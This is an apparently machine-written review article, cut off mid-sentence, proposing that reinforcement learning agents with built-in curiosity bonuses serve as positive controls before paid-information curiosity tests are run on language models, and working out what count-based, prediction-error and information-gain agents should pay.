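# Reinforcement learning agents with built-in curiosity rewards as positive controls for curiosity tests

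## Paying for useless information, and why a test of it needs a positive control

Curiosity, the desire to find things out, is hard to measure because nobody can see a subject's motives. One common method, the paid-information test, lets the subject give up some reward to learn something it cannot use. A subject that keeps doing so appears to value the information for its own sake. Researchers have run such tests on people, monkeys, birds and mice, and could run one on a language model, a program trained to predict the next words of a text. Before anyone trusts the result, it would help to know whether the test can detect curiosity in a machine at all. Reinforcement learning agents are suitable for checking this because their designers can add a form of curiosity and remove it.

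In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current situation, or state, then receives a number (the reward) and moves to another state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. Ady and Pilarski (2017) point out in *Comparing Reinforcement Learning Methods for Computational Curiosity through Behavioural Analysis* that a designer who chooses the reward signal therefore chooses the agent's motivation.

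Extrinsic reward is what the task itself pays, such as points in a game or money in a lottery. Intrinsic reward, or a curiosity bonus, is an extra amount that the agent's own program computes for novelty, surprise or learning. In the usual formal treatment, which *Causality in the human niche* (2025) summarises, the agent maximises the sum of the two. The total can take the form

r = r_ext + β · r_int

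where β sets the weight of the bonus. Designers have several formulas for r_int, but in all of them a β of zero leaves an agent for which only the task's pay counts.

Information is instrumental if it can improve a decision, as when a surgeon orders a biopsy before deciding whether to operate. Non-instrumental information cannot improve the subject's later rewards in the task. For example, if a raffle has been drawn and any prize will arrive by post on Friday, a ticket holder who pays a dollar on Monday to hear the result gains only knowledge, unless they would use it to plan the week's spending. Experimenters have to rule out such uses. A subject that maximises only extrinsic reward will never pay for non-instrumental information, and will be indifferent to it when it is free.

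Wang and Hayden (2019), in *Monkeys are curious about counterfactual outcomes*, use three criteria for calling an animal curious:

1. The animal gives up reward to get the information.
2. The information brings no immediate practical or strategic benefit.
3. The price the animal will pay depends systematically on how much information is on offer.

The third criterion helps to exclude an animal that simply likes one of the options, say for its colour. It requires a measure of information, and Wang and Hayden used Shannon entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. The result of a lottery that pays out nine times in ten carries about 0.47 bits, because it is more predictable. Their macaques gave up fluid to see what they would have received from a gamble they had not chosen, and they gave up more when that gamble had higher entropy. The word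 "immediate" in the second criterion is loose, because knowing how a rejected gamble turned out might still guide a later choice. A test for machines should therefore use the stricter definition, under which the information cannot raise any later reward in the task.

### A lottery with a price on early news

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) ran the experiment that adapts most easily to a machine, reported in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. In each trial, participants chose which of two sets of cards to watch, then waited 18 seconds to learn whether they had won 20 cents or nothing, with even odds. During the wait, five cards from the chosen set turned over one by one, each red or black. In the informative set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards a loss. In the uninformative set, the colours were unrelated to the result.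 The two sets looked alike and took equally long, and the instructions explained that the choice did not affect the lottery.

The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents. The experimenters deducted this price only from a win, so nobody could lose money on a trial. At a price of c cents, the informative set had an expected payment of (20 − c)/2 cents, compared with 10 cents for the uninformative set. A participant who chose the informative set at 5 cents therefore gave up a quarter of the trial's expected payment.

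Forty people completed the first experiment. They chose the informative set on 43.95% of trials, more often than someone who cared only about money would have. Such a person would choose at random when the information was free and refuse it at every other price. Because the four prices came up equally often, that person would choose the informative set on 12.5% of trials. Someone who always took free information but never paid for it would choose it on 25%. The participants gave up 2.87% of their available winnings, about a quarter of the 11.25% they would have given up by buying the information at every price.

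The pattern across prices is better evidence than either average. Participants chose the informative set on well over half of the free trials, chose it less as the price rose, and still chose it on some trials at 5 cents. A few purchases could be mistakes, so Bennett and colleagues fitted two models that both allowed for random error. The model that added a penalty for uncertainty described 37 of the 40 people better than the model based only on money. The preference also held steady over the experiment's seven blocks, whereas it should have fallen if people were buying at first only to learn how the game worked. To keep everyone looking at both sets, the experimenters replaced a card with a white X on about a tenth of the trials and took a dollar from anyone who failed to press a key in time. A second experiment, with 40 other people and cards that turned at varying speeds, gave nearly the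 same averages (42.89% and 2.75%).

Every bet in the lottery had even odds, so each result carried one bit of information. Because that amount never varied, the experiment bears on the first two of Wang and Hayden's criteria but not the third. A version for machines would have to vary the odds from trial to trial as well as the price.

People will also accept pain to get useless information. Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *When knowledge hurts*, had 40 people choose whether to accept painful heat on the forearm to learn immediately how much a coin flip had won them. They kept the winnings either way. Participants accepted less often as the pain increased, but they accepted even the high level on nearly half of the trials. They also accepted more often when the two possible sums were further apart, although the answer provided one bit of information in every case. Their willingness to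 accept pain therefore seems to depend on more than the number of bits they receive.

*Representations of the intrinsic value of information in mouse orbitofrontal cortex* (Bussell, Badman and colleagues, 2023), a preprint later published in *Nature Neuroscience* in July 2026, adds mice as the newest species. Thirsty mice chose between two ports that gave water equally often, but only one port had odours that predicted the outcome. The 36 mice chose that port on 78% of free choices. By reducing the water there for six of them, the experimenters found that these mice valued the information at about 4 to 6 microlitres of water.

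### What a null result is worth

Suppose a laboratory tests a well for a certain bacterium. A technician spreads a drop of the water on a dish of nutrient jelly, keeps it warm overnight and looks for colonies in the morning. The technician also puts two other dishes in the same incubator, one with a living culture of the bacterium and one with sterile water. The culture is the positive control, a case known to have the property being tested for, and it checks that the method can detect that property. The sterile water is the negative control, a case known to lack the property, and it checks that the method does not give false positives. If no colonies grow from either the well water or the culture, something is wrong with the test, perhaps the incubator, and the technician still doesn't know whether the well contains the bacterium.

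A language model that plays Bennett's lottery for points and never buys the news may have no curiosity, but other explanations would produce the same refusals. It may never have worked out which set of cards was the informative one. It may have followed an instruction to maximise points so strictly that nothing else could affect its choices. Or its curiosity may have been too weak to make it give up even the smallest number of points required for the news.

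Suppose a test flags a curious subject with probability s and wrongly flags an incurious one with probability f. A null result then multiplies the odds that the subject is curious by (1 − s)/(1 − f). With invented figures of s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, and even odds to start, a null result lowers the probability of curiosity from 50% to about 10%. If s is only 0.1, the probability falls to about 49%, so the null result provides almost no evidence. If nobody has tried the test on a subject known to be curious, s could be either of these numbers.

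Negative findings about language models already exist. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions in the working environments of language models doing computer tasks. In one set of tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came across a notice offering the full solution in 97.54% of attempts and used it in 0.53%. Engländer and colleagues conclude in their subtitle that language models lack "environmental curiosity". This was not a paid-information test, since the information was free and extremely useful, but the result is similarly hard to interpret. A model might ignore a ready-made answer out of habit, or because using it resembles cheating. Engländer and colleagues did show that their measure can vary. On another set of tasks, the same model used the planted solution in 11% of runs with little reasoning and 37% with a lot. Many null results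 lack such evidence, but it does not show what a curious agent would have scored.

### Why people and animals make poor known cases

The test already has people as positive controls, but their results may not carry over to software. Comparative psychologists do use human results to interpret null results in animals. Haseltine and Beran (2024), in *For the Sake of Curiosity*, found that humans collected counterfactual information on a computerised gambling task and capuchin monkeys did not. The human result shows that the task can elicit the behaviour in people, but not that it would do so in a curious capuchin. Software differs from people even more than capuchins do, so the inference is weaker still. *Position* (2025), a paper on giving psychological tests to language models, argues that a test calibrated on one population must be validated again for another.

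Validating the test on the people in Melbourne is also circular, because the only evidence of their curiosity is that they pay for useless information and do similar things elsewhere, which is the kind of behaviour the test measures. That behaviour also has more than one possible explanation. Bennett and colleagues concede that choices alone may not distinguish a desire for information from a dislike of uncertainty. *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, leaves the same question open for Bussell's mice and adds that knowing what is coming may make the wait more pleasant. Wang and Hayden used counterfactual gambles because the information in earlier animal work usually predicted a reward, so the preference for it might have been a by-product of ordinary reinforcement. *To know or not to know?*, a review of the animal experiments,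 judges that the most convincing evidence of human-like curiosity comes mainly from one species, the rhesus macaque.

This doesn't make it likely that people lack curiosity, but it does make them a poor standard for calibrating a test, because experimenters can't look up the strength of a participant's drive, halve it, or remove it and test the same person again. They can do all of this with a reinforcement learning agent, because the bonus is a term in the program and β is a number. Setting β to zero gives the matched agent without the bonus, which serves as the negative control. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) argue more generally that because a machine, unlike a patient, can be copied exactly, the proper baseline for any treatment is an identical untreated copy, with both run many times because chance affects their choices.

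Schulz and Scheuber also give a reason to distrust a positive result from a language model. Because its training text describes how people behave, the model may reproduce a human response without any underlying process like the human one. They audited 43 studies in which researchers applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none had excluded this possibility. A small agent that has never processed a sentence about curiosity cannot pass the test by imitation.

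### The proposal

The procedure runs in a fixed order:

1. Build agents with a curiosity bonus, together with matched agents whose bonus is zero.
2. Give all of them the paid-information test, with prices and amounts of information that vary.
3. Check that the test separates them: the curious agents should pay, within limits that follow from the size of their bonus, and the matched agents should not.
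4. Only then give the test to a language model.

If the test fails at step three, a result from step four has no clear meaning, whichever way it comes out.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this whole sequence, though parts of it have precedents. Ady and Pilarski ran a simple learning agent with each of four curiosity rewards, and once with task reward only, on a task with three actions whose rewards were constant, random, or slowly rising and falling. The versions behaved differently, and the one rewarded for the size of its prediction errors favoured the random action. But the curious versions maximised only their curiosity reward, so they never had to weigh it against task reward. *AuditBench* (2026) applies the logic of positive controls to traits other than curiosity by training hidden behaviours into language models and checking whether auditing methods can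 find them.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) describe the test closest to this proposal, but they do not run it. Among actions of similar value to the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and that preference should disappear when the experimenter switches off the intrinsic signal. Because the actions have similar value, the agent gives up little or no task value by choosing the informative one, so the test omits the sacrifice that Wang and Hayden require. The experimenter must also know where the signal is to switch it off, and an off-the-shelf language model has no labelled curiosity term to set to zero. For such models, Amayuelas and colleagues recommend concluding that curiosity "has not been demonstrated" until someone has tested them, which is a weaker claim than saying that it is absent.

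## What is known about an agent with a built-in curiosity bonus

An agent with a curiosity bonus, r_int, maximises extrinsic reward plus β times that bonus. All the agents in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), which compares bonuses on Atari video games, do this. The value of β means little by itself, because it scales r_int, and designers choose different formulas for r_int that reward different things.

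### Five formulas for the bonus

The simplest bonus is count-based, giving the agent β/√n for an action it has tried n times in a given state. If β is 1, the bonus is 1 on the first try, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) explains that the bonus shrinks at this rate because statistical uncertainty about an action's effects does too as data accumulate.

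Counting fails when states hardly ever repeat. Two frames of a video game may differ by a few pixels, and a plain counter would treat both as new. Bellemare and colleagues therefore compute a pseudo-count from a density model, a program that assigns each state a probability based on the states seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a state just before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability of the same state just after. If the model worked like a counter, with N̂ sightings in n̂ steps, ρ would equal N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving for N̂ gives

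N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For example, if the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count N̂ is 2, the correct count for a state seen twice in a hundred steps. A new frame that resembles familiar ones gets a pseudo-count above zero, so its bonus is smaller. An agent with this kind of bonus learned to cross 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

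A prediction-error agent has a model that forecasts the next observation, and its bonus is the size of the mistake. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write his bonus as the distance between the forecast ŝ and the actual observation s:

r_int = ‖ŝ_{t+1} − s_{t+1}‖

A curiosity bonus based on prediction error shrinks as the agent's forecasts improve. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, computes this bonus from a compressed description φ of each observation, as ‖φ(s_{t+1}) − φ̂(s_{t+1})‖², where φ̂ is the forecast. Hou, An and Du (2025) explain in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that φ captures the parts of the environment that the agent can control, which makes the bonus less sensitive to irrelevant background changes.

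*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that computes the bonus from two neural networks. One, f, has random weights that never change. The other, f̂, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the output of f, and the bonus for an observation x is the prediction error ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². The error is large for observations unlike those in the agent's past and falls as they become familiar, so the bonus roughly measures novelty. Burda and colleagues also divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much the agent's intrinsic returns vary. This keeps the scale steady from game to game, but a fixed β no longer adds a fixed number of points per unit of error. An experimenter who wants to know the size of the drive therefore has to record the bonus after the division.

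An information-gain agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of its environment and updates it after every observation. Its bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the updated distribution has moved from the old one:

r_int = KL(after ‖ before)

If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely at the start, the first toss provides on average about 0.28 bits of information about the bias. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the next toss provides about 0.007 bits, although its result is as hard to guess as the first. For density models that never lower a state's probability after seeing it, Bellemare and colleagues prove that information gain is at most 1/N̂. After 100 sightings, information gain is therefore at most 0.01, while a count-based bonus with β = 1 would still be 0.1. Information gain is easy to calculate for a coin, but Hou and colleagues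 note that it takes a great deal of computation for agents that work from images.

Learning progress, the last of the five, rewards improvement in the forecasts. Schmidhuber proposed a version of this in 1991 too, in which the bonus is the error on an observation before a training step minus the error on the same observation afterwards. Learning Progress Monitoring, the method of Hou and colleagues, adds a network that estimates how wrong the previous version of the forecasting model would have been:

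r_int = E[ε_old] − ε_new

where ε is the logarithm of the mean squared error. Once training stops improving the forecasts, the two terms match and the bonus falls to zero. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that this bonus is at least a constant multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call it a monotone indicator of information gain, but a lower bound does not guarantee that more information always brings a larger bonus.

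### The noisy TV problem

Some of these bonuses can trap an agent in front of something random. Suppose a prediction-error agent explores a building where one room has a television showing static, with 200 pixels that each turn black (0) or white (1) at random.

1. At first the agent's model forecasts everything badly, so every room brings a bonus.
2. With practice, the errors in the other rooms fall towards zero, and the bonus there falls with them.
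3. For the static, the best possible forecast is mid-grey in every pixel. It is wrong by 0.5 each time, which adds up to a distance of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. No amount of training can lower this.
4. The television now brings the largest bonus in the building, so the agent learns to stay there and stops collecting data about anything else.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a virtual maze with a television whose channel the agent could change. The television slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually reached the maze's reward consistently. The compressed description in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module gives little protection against this problem, because the agent's own action changes the channel. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) lists this weakness to a "remote control" among the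 method's known failures.

Randomness in the game itself can trap an agent rewarded for forecasting errors, even without a television. Burda and colleagues used a version of *Montezuma's Revenge* that sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not tell which room it would be in next. The agent rewarded for forecasting errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for an agent with random network distillation. Burda and colleagues give a coin toss as another example of randomness that attracts such an agent, which is relevant to the paid-information test because that test offers news about lotteries.

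Bhaskara and Wang compared several bonuses on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 pixels, and each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agents received no task reward. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured how well each agent's model predicted the half with fixed patterns.

| Source of the bonus | Time in the learnable half, late in training | Final forecast error there |
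|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | about 0% | 7.11 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 32.2% | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 58.7% | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, given the agent's position | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 1.3% | 6.84 |
| Prediction error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 70.9% | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise | 95.3% | 1.74 |

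Random network distillation avoided the trap only when its input was the agent's position. Burda and colleagues had argued that predicting a fixed network's output removes the problem of randomness. That holds when chance decides which of two familiar rooms comes next, but static stays novel because every frame is a new picture.

The count-based agent was not trapped, but it learned poorly. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the time it spent in the noisy half. Their figures do not fit this explanation well, since the randomly moving agent spent even more time there and finished with less than half the error. Random movement did better than four of the bonuses, partly because the grid had no walls. An ideal information-gain agent, which the comparison did not include, should also stop seeking out the static once its model has learned that every pixel behaves like a fair coin flip, because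 more static would not change the model.

Newer methods reduce the problem but have not solved it in general. The learned noise estimate in the table is Bhaskara and Wang's own proposal, and they have tested it only on this grid. Hou and colleagues gave agents a simulated car and an extra action that froze the car and displayed random numbers. Without the extra action, agents with Pathak-type curiosity visited 90.9% of possible states, more than the 76.5% visited by agents with Learning Progress Monitoring. Adding the action reduced these shares to 12.8% and 67.0%, respectively.

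Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, object that all such methods infer learning from changes in forecast error. A network's error can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly, and a bonus based on the change would be zero until the drop. Instead, they measure how strongly an observation affects the weights that recent training has been moving in a consistent direction, because the effects of noise tend to cancel out. When they made up to 75% of the labels in an image task random, prediction error favoured the noisiest images, while their measure spread the effort almost evenly. They concede that learning progress is an abstract target that nobody can measure directly. This matters less for a control experiment than for a robot, because the experimenter builds the environment and sets its noise level.

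### What the designer knows and what has to be observed

The designer of a curious agent knows its reward function exactly. The formula is in the code, and the program can log the bonus at every step. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) treats the reward function as a representation of the agent's preferences. The agent's policy is separate, and training may not produce one that fully serves those preferences. The designer can learn what policy training produced only by watching the agent.

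Burda and colleagues observed a behavior that nobody had programmed into their agent. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that the bonus for dangerous moments stays high because these moments are hard to reach and therefore remain rare in the agent's experience. The agent also failed to save two of the first level's four keys for the last two doors, which a curious player might do and which was necessary to finish the level. The bonus for saving the keys was too small to outweigh the immediate reward for opening nearer doors.

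An agent with a built-in curiosity bonus may still explore badly, because the bonus can run out too early. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, describe a failure called detachment, in which an agent uses up the bonus at the edge of the territory it knows, leaves without crossing into the unexplored part, and has no incentive to come back.

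If an agent with a curiosity bonus doesn't buy information, that doesn't prove the test is faulty, because the agent may have failed to learn the behaviour its reward favours. In a lottery with a handful of states, the experimenter can calculate the best policy and compare the agent's behaviour with it. If the best policy is to buy information and the agent doesn't, the training is at fault.

The agent's code does not settle whether to call the agent curious. Lu and colleagues point out that information in reinforcement learning is normally a means to reward. An information-gain bonus rewards the agent for gaining information as an end in itself, but people may reasonably disagree about whether that amounts to curiosity. Psychologists have no agreed formula for curiosity to compare it with. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) suggests that curious attention over short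 periods may itself depend on several different rewards, for novelty, surprise or prediction error.

### The objection that these agents are not curious

Ady and colleagues argue that standard bonuses miss what people usually mean by the word. Their subject is specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information, such as who committed the murder in a detective novel. They give it five properties:

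- **Directedness:** the learner acts to get that particular answer.
- **Cessation when satisfied:** the motivation ends once the learner has it.
- **Voluntary exposure:** the learner seeks out situations that raise questions, for instance by buying the novel.
- **Transience:** the curiosity ends if something else takes the learner's attention.
- **Coherent long-term learning:** the questions build on what the learner already knows.

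A bonus rewards the agent for being in a situation, which encourages it to return, whereas a mystery reader who has learned the murderer's name has no reason to keep rereading that page. The agent also receives the bonus only after making an observation, so it is rewarded for things it has already seen. Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022) conclude in a companion paper, *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, that intrinsic rewards produce behaviour "conceptually unlike curiosity".

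They also built an agent with the first three properties, in an 11-by-11 grid with no rewards. When the agent entered the central square, this raised a "question", and the program placed the answer in a square near the top. A temporary set of values led the agent straight to the answer and reset to zero on arrival, while a permanent set recorded its lasting preferences. Over 30 runs of 5,000 steps, the permanent value built up at the square that raised questions and stayed low at the squares that answered them. The agent had learned to look for questions and had little reason to revisit old answers. However, the researchers had programmed where the questions arose, so the agent did not identify gaps in its knowledge by itself.

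The objection applies more to some bonuses than to others. A prediction-error agent watching static clearly violates cessation, and a count-based agent still gets 71% of its first bonus for looking at the same answer a second time. An information-gain agent stops when satisfied, because it gets no bonus for an answer it already knows for certain. But none of the five formulas has a term for transience or for the value of a question apart from its answer.

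A positive control arguably needs only a known preference of the kind the test is meant to measure, even if it isn't curious in the full human sense. Ady and colleagues themselves include paying for non-instrumental information among the things people do to satisfy their curiosity. Suppose an agent's bonus makes a piece of information it can't use worth three points, and the agent has learned to give up one point to get it. If a test doesn't detect this preference, the test has failed, whether or not the drive is called curiosity.

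This reply is strongest for information-gain agents, because their bonus is defined as the amount they learn. A count-based agent prefers novelty, so it would collect the same bonus for pressing a rarely used button whether or not the button revealed anything. It serves as a control only if the experimenter has designed the task so that novel actions also provide information. Prediction-error bonuses require the same caution, because prediction error can be high where there is nothing to learn.

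The reply doesn't support a stronger conclusion about language models either. Detecting these agents' preferences doesn't show that a test can distinguish a desire for a particular answer from an attraction to static. If a model passes, the experimenter can infer that it behaves as if it values the information, and specific curiosity remains one possible explanation. To test that explanation, the experimenter could offer to sell the same answer again right after revealing it. A subject that wanted only the answer should refuse. For this version of the test, the grid agent that Ady and colleagues built would be a better model for the positive control than any of the five standard bonuses.

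## What each kind of curious agent should pay

Before using a curious agent as a positive control, an experimenter has to work out what its bonus should make it do, which varies a great deal between bonuses. In some versions of the paid-information test, an agent with a strong curiosity bonus should refuse to buy, and one kind of agent should prefer not to know even when the information is free. The prices and purchase counts below are calculated from the bonus formulas under stated assumptions. They are not experimental results, although published simulations and proofs support some of them.

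### Two ways to sell the result of a coin toss

In both designs, a fair coin lands out of the agent's sight, and the agent can pay c points to learn how it landed.

**Design A** lets the agent give up points to learn the result of a coin flip early. Heads wins 2 points, tails wins nothing, and the result appears after 15 steps whatever the agent does. At the start, the agent picks one of two cues. The informative cue deducts c points and shows a symbol that matches the coin. The uninformative cue deducts nothing and shows one of two symbols at random. The lottery of Bennett and colleagues and the coin-flip experiment of Bode and colleagues both follow this plan, though the latter uses pain instead of a deduction.

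**Design B** sells the result of the toss, which affects no payoff. An agent that declines sees a blank screen and never learns the result. *Real or bogus*, a study of why people fall for phishing, includes a human version. A computer picks one of several lotteries to set each participant's earnings, then reveals the earnings but not the lottery. Participants state how much they would pay, from 0 to 4, to learn which lottery it was, and the computer draws a random price in the same range. Anyone who stated more than the price pays the price and learns the answer. The stated amount doesn't affect the price, so participants have no reason to understate it, and a single answer gives the most they would pay. For an artificial agent, the experimenter can calculate that maximum from the code.

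The calculations assume an agent that maximises extrinsic reward plus its weighted bonus, makes no mistakes and already knows what each option does. It compares the options by their total reward on the current trial. Unless stated otherwise, it doesn't discount later steps, the weight of the bonus is 1 and the price is 0.1 points. Under these assumptions, the matched agent without the bonus never buys at a positive price in either design.

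### Count-based agents

In design B, a count-based agent gets a bonus of β/√n for its nth purchase. If it has declined so often that declining no longer brings a noticeable bonus, it should buy as long as

β/√n > c, or n < (β/c)²

With β = 1 and c = 0.1, the agent buys about 100 times and then stops, having spent about 10 points and collected about 18.6 points of bonus. The number of purchases is inversely proportional to the square of the price, so halving the price raises the number to about 400, and doubling it lowers the number to about 25.

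The assumption about declining matters because an agent that is new to both options also gets a bonus for declining, which makes buying less attractive. After 400 refusals, that bonus is still 0.05, and the agent will have bought only about 44 times.

The number of times the agent buys at a price of 0.1 also depends on the exact formula. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list a count bonus that falls as 1/n, with which the agent would stop after about 10 purchases. In their Atari experiments, Bellemare and colleagues used 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count. This formula gives 0.5 for a result never seen before and about 0.05 for a result seen once, so the agent would buy exactly once if the program treated heads and tails as the same screen.

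Some novelty bonuses never run out. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues define a state's novelty as the negative logarithm of its relative frequency, which is its share of everything the agent has seen. If the agent stops buying, the result screens become a smaller share of its experience and their novelty rises again. With only three screens (heads, tails and blank), an agent with this bonus should settle at buying on about 64% of trials and stay there for as long as the experiment lasts.

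In design A, novelty gives a count-based agent no reason to prefer the informative cue. If the experimenter uses new pictures for both cues on every trial, each cue brings the same bonus, so the agent always takes the free one.

With fixed pictures, the agent sometimes pays for the informative cue. It takes the free cue on the first trial, which lowers that cue's next bonus to 0.71. The untried informative cue still has a bonus of 1, or 0.9 after the price, so the agent buys it. But it would pay just as readily for the uninformative cue if that cue had the price instead. An experimenter can detect this by charging for each cue on half of the trials.

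### Prediction-error agents

Code heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best forecast for a fair coin is 0.5, which misses by 0.5 every time, so the squared error is 0.25 however many tosses the agent has seen. In design B, the agent can forecast the blank screen perfectly, and declining brings no bonus. If η is the weight of the bonus, a prediction-error agent should therefore buy without end whenever

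c < 0.25η

With η = 1 and a price of 0.1 points, the agent gains a net 0.15 from every purchase. After 1,000 trials, it will have spent 100 points on results that did nothing to improve its forecast of the next toss, which is a version of the noisy TV problem.

The threshold of 0.25η applies to squared errors, the form that Hou and colleagues give for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. With an unsquared distance, as in Schmidhuber's bonus, it would be 0.5η. Other agents receive a bonus for surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability they had assigned to what they then saw. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* points out that even a perfect model leaves such an agent with an expected bonus equal to the entropy of the event. For a fair coin, the entropy is one bit, or about 0.69 nats (using natural logarithms), so the threshold is about 0.69η.

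Some error-based bonuses behave differently. Random network distillation also uses a squared error, but its bonus fades because the two result screens soon become familiar. Hou and colleagues list another method that subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error. If the estimate is accurate and fully subtracted, the 0.25 of noise cancels the coin's 0.25 of error, and the agent stops buying.

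For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, this is 0.09, so the agent declines at a price of 0.1. The most it will pay therefore rises with the uncertainty of the toss. In design B, this agent would meet all three of Wang and Hayden's criteria for curiosity: it gives up reward, it gets no practical benefit, and the most it will pay depends on how much information is available.

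Design A reverses the agent's preference. Each trial now has two moments at which its forecast can fail, when the cue appears and when the result appears:

- **Informative cue:** the agent can't predict the symbol, which gives an error of 0.25. The result then matches the symbol, so its error is zero. The total is 0.25.
- **Uninformative cue:** the agent can't predict the symbol, and the symbol doesn't help it predict the result. Each gives an error of 0.25, for a total of 0.5.

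The agent should choose the uninformative cue even when it could see the informative one without giving up any reward, and should sacrifice as much as 0.25η to avoid learning the result early. This preference depends on the uninformative cue's symbol varying, a detail that an experimenter might consider unimportant. If the symbol were always the same, both totals would be 0.25, and the agent would be indifferent between the cues when neither required a sacrifice.

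### Information-gain agents

An information-gain agent's purchases depend on what its model of the environment represents. If the agent is learning the coin's bias and starts by treating every bias as equally likely, the first look is worth 0.28 bits, or 0.193 nats. This is the result's entropy of 0.693 nats minus the 0.5 nats of uncertainty that would remain, on average, even if the agent knew the bias exactly.

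Yu and Goyal (2023), in *Principle of Information Increase*, a paper on quantum measurement that uses coin tosses as its model, give the formula for every later toss. For large n, the expected gain approaches 1/(2n). The first few values depend slightly on how the earlier tosses came out:

| Look | Expected information gain (nats) |
|---|---|
| First | 0.193 |
| Second | 0.137 |
| Third | 0.104 to 0.110 |
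| Fourth | 0.084 to 0.090 |

At a price of 0.1, the information-gain agent in design B should buy three times and then stop. Lowering the price prolongs its buying less than it would for a count-based agent. At a price of 0.01, the information-gain agent should buy about 50 times and the count-based agent about 10,000 times. In design A, the agent should buy nothing, because it eventually sees every toss for free and can learn the bias that way.

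Simulations also show that agents seeking information gain lose interest in randomness, while surprise-seeking agents do not. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), agents moved around a grid containing a dispenser that gave rewards at random. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser, but the agent seeking information gain wandered off at random once it had nothing left to learn. Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated 500 agents with each bonus in a network of images with a random region, and gave them no reward for reaching the goal. By the fifth episode, more than half of the surprise-seeking agents failed to leave the random region within 3,000 actions. With each episode, the information-gain agents spent less of their time there, while the novelty-seeking agents spent more.

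The agent's loss of interest is an advantage for a designer. Caron and colleagues prove that, under mild statistical conditions, the information-gain bonus goes to zero as data accumulate, and the value the agent assigns to each state approaches the value it would assign with task reward alone. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) treats Bayesian information gain as the theoretically optimal objective for intrinsic curiosity. But because the bonus fades, the agent is a poor positive control for a long test with a single coin. After three purchases at a price of 0.1, it makes the same choices as the matched agent without the bonus.

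A designer could instead have the agent keep a belief about how each toss landed. Every toss then starts with one bit of uncertainty, and seeing the result removes it. In design B, this agent should pay up to 0.69 points on every trial, even for a coin it knows to be fair.

In design A, the same agent gets its bit either way, now or 15 steps later. Without discounting, early news is worth nothing extra. Many reinforcement learning agents do discount, however, and count a reward t steps away at γᵗ of its value, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 15 steps, the early bit is worth

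0.693 × (1 − 0.99¹⁵) ≈ 0.097

That is just under the price of 0.1, so the agent should refuse. It would accept at 0.09.

### Agents that dislike uncertainty

None of these agents has a strong reason to pay for early news, but people do pay for it. A designer can build an agent that should pay by having its program deduct k points at every step for each bit of uncertainty about the coin. In design A, this agent spends 15 steps with one bit unresolved if it takes the uninformative cue. With k = 0.01, it loses 0.15 points that way, so it should pay up to that much for the informative cue. The uncertainty returns with every toss, so the agent should keep buying the cue at a price of 0.1 points.

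In design B, the designer has to decide how long the penalty for an unanswered question lasts. If it lasts 15 steps, the agent should again give up at most 0.15 in reward for the answer. If it never ends and the agent doesn't discount future rewards, the total penalty has no limit, so the agent should give up any amount of reward for the answer.

The model that Bennett and colleagues fitted to their participants resembles this agent but doesn't deduct a fixed amount. Their uncertainty-penalty model shrinks the value of whatever comes later. In the lottery, the participant makes no further choices after picking a set of cards, and the value of a state s is

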